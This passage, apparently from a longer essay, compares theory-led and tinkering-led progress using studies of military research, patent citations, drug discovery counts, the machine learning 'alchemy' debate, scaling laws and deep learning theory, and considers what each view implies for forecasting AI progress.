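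Hindsight looked back about 20 years, to the end of the war, whereas TRACES looked back about 50. In TRACES, about 70% of the undirected research had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented research. If 70 of 100 events were undirected and 30 were mission-oriented, a study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of the undirected events and about 19 of the others, so the undirected share would fall from 70% to 53%. The shorter period explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain a figure as low as Hindsight's 0.3%.

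The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight counted only what made a new weapon better than the old one, so it left out the science that both relied on. TRACES seems to have chosen innovations that clearly came from science. Politics also played some part. Science agencies objected to a draft of the Hindsight report, and the final version omitted the statement that the contribution of recent undirected science was "very small".

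The two results are compatible if basic science helps to create new technologies and engineers then make most of the improvements. Hindsight accepted that undirected science could be valuable over 50 years or more. On this reading, a forecast should depend mainly on engineering over the next five or ten years and more on science over the next fifty. But neither study measured how fast any technology improved.

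### Patents that cite science

Patents allow a broader test, because they list the earlier patents and scientific papers that they build on. Kellogg Insight describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these citations to join 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers into one network. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were linked by citations to a later patent, and 61% of patents were linked back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps.

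The distance between patents and scientific research varies by field. Molecular biology patents tend to be close to science, while patents for simple mechanical goods are much further away. Among the sciences, computer science is close to patents and pure mathematics is far from them.

These links are evidence against the claim that inventors hardly use science. They are much weaker evidence that science comes first, because a chain of four citations doesn't show that the paper at the end made the invention possible. Closeness to science does seem to affect a patent's value. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more novel and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. These findings concern risk and reward, not how quickly a technology improves.

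Benson and Magee directly tested whether closeness to science affects how fast a technology improves. For each of the 28 technologies with measured improvement rates, they calculated the share of its patents' citations that went to non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles. The average share ranged from 4% to 84%. Genome sequencing was among the technologies closest to science, with 93% of its patents citing at least one such source, compared with 16% of patents for transmitting information by electrical wire.

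Across 28 technologies, Benson and Magee found no clear link between reliance on science and faster improvement. The correlation was 0.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3), and it fell to −0.03 when they used only the 100 most-cited patents in each technology. With such a small sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a strong link is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

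Benson and Magee were surprised by this result and still think science may matter. Citations don't capture what inventors learned at university, perhaps from research done decades earlier, or what they learn by talking to scientists. Science might also help most with the hardest problems. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson compare science to a map that guides inventors' search, and they think it is most useful when many parts of a design interact. Technologies with such designs tend to improve slowly, which could hide the benefit of science.

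Another possibility, which Benson and Magee call a rising sea, is that every field can use science and inventions from every other field, but some technologies improve much more as a result. How fast a field advances would then depend much more on its physical properties, such as how many parts have to change together, than on whether its inventors read scientific papers.

### Drugs found with and without a theory

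Drug research allows a fairer comparison than most fields, because theory-led and tinkering-led drugs must pass the same clinical trials. In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body that they think drives a disease, then look for a drug that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they test many chemicals on cells or animals and keep those with a useful effect, even if nobody knows how they work. Target-based discovery became dominant after molecular biology advanced in the 1980s.

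In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined the drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. They counted 50 first-in-class small molecules, which are ordinary chemical drugs that treat disease through a new mechanism. Phenotypic screening, which relies more on trial and error, produced 28 of them. Target-based discovery, which relies more on theory, produced 17, although most companies were then concentrating on targets. Among drugs that followed an existing mechanism, target-based discovery produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. Theory was therefore better at exploiting known mechanisms than at finding new ones, which is the reverse of the pattern that would reconcile Hindsight with TRACES, in which science starts a technology and engineering improves it.

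Researchers at the drug company Novartis later extended the count to 2013 and found that target-based discovery had produced most first-in-class drugs. The two counts differ partly because the Novartis researchers counted biologics (drugs, such as antibodies, that living cells produce) as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony left them out of their best-known comparison.

| First-in-class drugs | Target-based | Other methods |
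|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony, small molecules, 1999–2008 | 17 | 33 |
| The same, with biologics counted as target-based | 42 | 33 |
| Novartis, 1999–2013 | 78 | 33 |
| The same, without biologics | 45 | 33 |

The definition of screening matters too. Of the 33 drugs in the Novartis count that began without a target, the researchers attributed only eight to phenotypic screening. The other 25 started from chemicals whose effects were already known.

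A third count looks much worse for theory. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and concluded that only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. But many approved drugs are older than the target-based approach, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the approach works now. Sadri also suggests that it may have helped cause the fall in drug companies' productivity. It can't be the main cause, because that decline, known as Eroom's law, began around 1950, before the approach became common.

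The Novartis researchers also found that the median time from the first publication of the underlying idea to approval was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 years for the others. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the count ends in 2013 and so includes only the quicker successes of a newer method. None of these studies reports how much companies spent on each method or how many projects failed, so we can't say which produces more drugs per dollar.

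Many successful drugs mix the two approaches. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes lenalidomide, a cancer drug that chemists developed from thalidomide after doctors noticed thalidomide's effects on patients. Researchers did not work out how lenalidomide acts until several years after its approval, and chemists now use that mechanism to design drugs that make cells destroy chosen proteins. This fits Mokyr's account well, since a lucky discovery led to new understanding, which gave chemists new things to try. Imatinib's designers, by contrast, aimed it at one abnormal protein in a type of leukaemia, but the drug also acts on other proteins, which probably helps it treat several other cancers.

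### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning researchers had their own version of this argument in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won a prize at the field's main conference, and in the acceptance talk Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had developed useful methods for making metals, dyes and glass, but they had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He worried that people were building important systems with methods nobody understood, and he asked for simple experiments and theorems to explain those methods.

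One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks train faster by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the distribution of those numbers stable. In 2018 researchers at MIT deliberately made the distribution unstable, and the technique still worked. Rahimi was right that the explanation was weak, but the technique was useful anyway.

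Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them, including the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also thought insisting on theory was dangerous. In his view, researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because the theory was missing, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

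*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also uses the steam engine and the aeroplane, but emphasises that thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines and that aerodynamics helped engineers design better aircraft. LeCun's examples therefore show that a field can start without theory, but not that it can keep improving without it.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

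Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programmers tried to encode what grandmasters know, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Adding human knowledge helped at first, but it later held researchers back.

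Sutton's lesson is an argument against building in knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess or grammar, though people sometimes take it as an argument against theory. A theory of how networks learn would be general, and it could help developers make better use of computing power. The Chinchilla result helped them do this by showing how to divide compute between model size and data. Sutton's lesson also implies that AI progress depends heavily on the growth of computing power, and the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute supports this.

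### Scaling laws that nobody can derive

The Chinchilla advice came from measurements, as did scaling laws, the power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists also found through measurement before they could explain them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws but have not agreed on one.

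One proposal concerns the number of independent ways in which the data vary, d. A model with N parameters can divide the space of possible inputs into roughly N small regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a flat surface to each region, its error there is proportional to the width squared. A loss that squares the error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, so

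loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.08, for example, would mean that the data vary in about 50 independent ways. Other proposals also predict power laws, for instance by assuming that a model learns many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Observing a power law therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Predicting the exponent before training would be a much better test, but Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet do this reliably for realistic models.

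The exponent seems to depend on the architecture as well as the data, since Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text. Researchers with a theory that could predict exponents might have identified the Transformer as a better design without the large experiments, and might find its successor. Without one, developers have to train models to compare designs, and forecasters have little basis for predicting when the next large improvement will come.

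### Where deep learning theory already helps

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory in the long run, but they concede that it plays little part in everyday practice and that training large models is still "more alchemy than science". They point to a few areas where theory has become useful.

The clearest example of theory helping AI developers is the choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. The best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one, and developers can't afford to test many settings at full size. Theorists studied what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide. They found that scaling the network's output in the usual way, by one over the square root of the width, leaves its internal representations almost unchanged during training, so it can't learn new features. Scaling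 the output by one over the width instead lets the network keep learning features at any size. Researchers used this result to derive rules for adjusting the settings, which let developers tune a small model and reuse the results on a large one.

These rules make tinkering cheaper and more reliable. Without them, a developer might reject a good idea because it seems to fail at scale, as the new optimisers did in Qiu, Chen and colleagues' tests when the settings were wrong.

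In other cases theorists are still catching up with experiments. In experiments published in 2021, the curvature of the loss rose during training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there while the loss continued to fall. A standard calculation might lead us to expect successful training to stay well below that value. In a valley with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. Theorists later found that this calculation fails because it assumes constant curvature, whereas in a real network the overshooting itself pushes the model towards flatter regions.

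It can also be hard to say whether theory or tinkering deserves the credit for an advance. Simon and colleagues list Muon among optimisers motivated by theory, yet it came from a contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. They also call it an open question why optimisers such as Muon beat simpler ones when training large language models. Muon's inventors had a mathematical reason to try it, but they needed the contest to show that it worked.

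### Whether the style of a field predicts its speed

Examples from other fields suggest that whether a field relies on theory or tinkering is a poor predictor of how fast it advances. Physics guided the invention of the transistor, and processor chips have improved by 1.44× a year. Nuclear reactors also came directly from physics, but their construction costs rose. Language models have improved quickly through trial and error. Batteries have also been developed largely by trying different materials, but the energy they store per kilogram has grown by only 1.07× a year. The distinction between theory-led and tinkering-led fields is rough, because every field uses both methods.

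Cheap trials could explain why tinkering and fast progress often appear together. It is usually easier to run a one-dollar test than to work out the answer, but people have to think before running a billion-dollar one. Low costs can therefore make a field rely on tinkering and also help it advance quickly, even if tinkering itself adds nothing to its speed. A forecaster who already knew the cost of AI experiments would learn little more from the fact that AI researchers tinker. Whether that cost is falling matters more for the future, because a falling cost allows the number of trials to keep growing.

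Donoho's argument has the same weakness when used as a forecast. Sharing code and data reduces the work each trial takes, but this benefit could shrink if the most informative experiments became too expensive for most researchers.

The formula for choosing among drug candidates, ρ × M(N), shows what theory could contribute as trials become more expensive. Here N is the number of ideas tested and ρ is how well the test predicts real results. Suppose an AI company tests 10,000 ideas on small models, with a ρ of 0.3. It can expect the idea that scores highest to be 1.16 standard deviations better than average. If useful experiments become 100 times as expensive and the budget stays the same, the company can test only 100 ideas, and that figure falls to 0.75. To get back to 1.16, it would have to raise ρ to 0.46. Better rules for predicting how small-model results carry over to large models could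 do that.

The different views therefore lead to different forecasts if AI experiments keep getting more expensive, as the largest training runs have:

- **Practice first (Kealey, Taleb and Ridley):** Progress should slow where tests are expensive and continue where they stay cheap, such as in tools and instructions for existing models.
- **Science first (Bush):** Theory can replace some of the missing experiments, but it may take decades to pay off, as much of the research in TRACES did.
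- **Mokyr's middle position:** Tinkering should bring smaller and smaller gains unless researchers come to understand why their methods work.
- **Sutton's Bitter Lesson:** Progress should depend mostly on whether computing power keeps growing.

So far the evidence fits Mokyr's view best, though not decisively. Developers found the Transformer and most later improvements without a theory that could have predicted their value. But as training runs grew, developers came to rely on scaling laws and rules for transferring settings, which are early forms of understanding. There is no clear sign yet that tinkering is producing smaller gains, but spending on compute has grown so quickly that it could hide a decline.

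### When AI systems supply the theory

AI systems could also change the balance between theory and tinkering by producing theory themselves. On Bush's view, this would speed up progress a great deal, because a good theory can make thousands of experiments unnecessary. Taleb's view implies that AI would help mostly by running more trials, with explanations coming later. The work that Google DeepMind's chief described in November, such as tuning settings, is closer to tinkering.

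In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that people should work on deep learning theory rather than wait for AI to understand itself. They said that theory is already useful and that AI was unlikely to solve the subject suddenly on its own. They expected the breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. The algorithm problems that AI systems solved in October and November 2026 make it less certain that AI won't suddenly solve the subject alone.

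Those problems were stated precisely, but much of deep learning theory is not. Simon and colleagues' open questions include how to define a "feature" that a network has learned and what kind of simplicity networks prefer. Someone has to decide what would count as a good answer before anyone can prove one. Predicting scaling exponents suits current AI systems better, because an experiment can check each prediction.

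Simon and colleagues also want a theory that people can understand, because they think humans will need it to oversee AI. A company that cared only about speed wouldn't need one. If an AI system found a formula that correctly ranked new model designs, the company could run fewer experiments even if nobody could explain why the formula worked.
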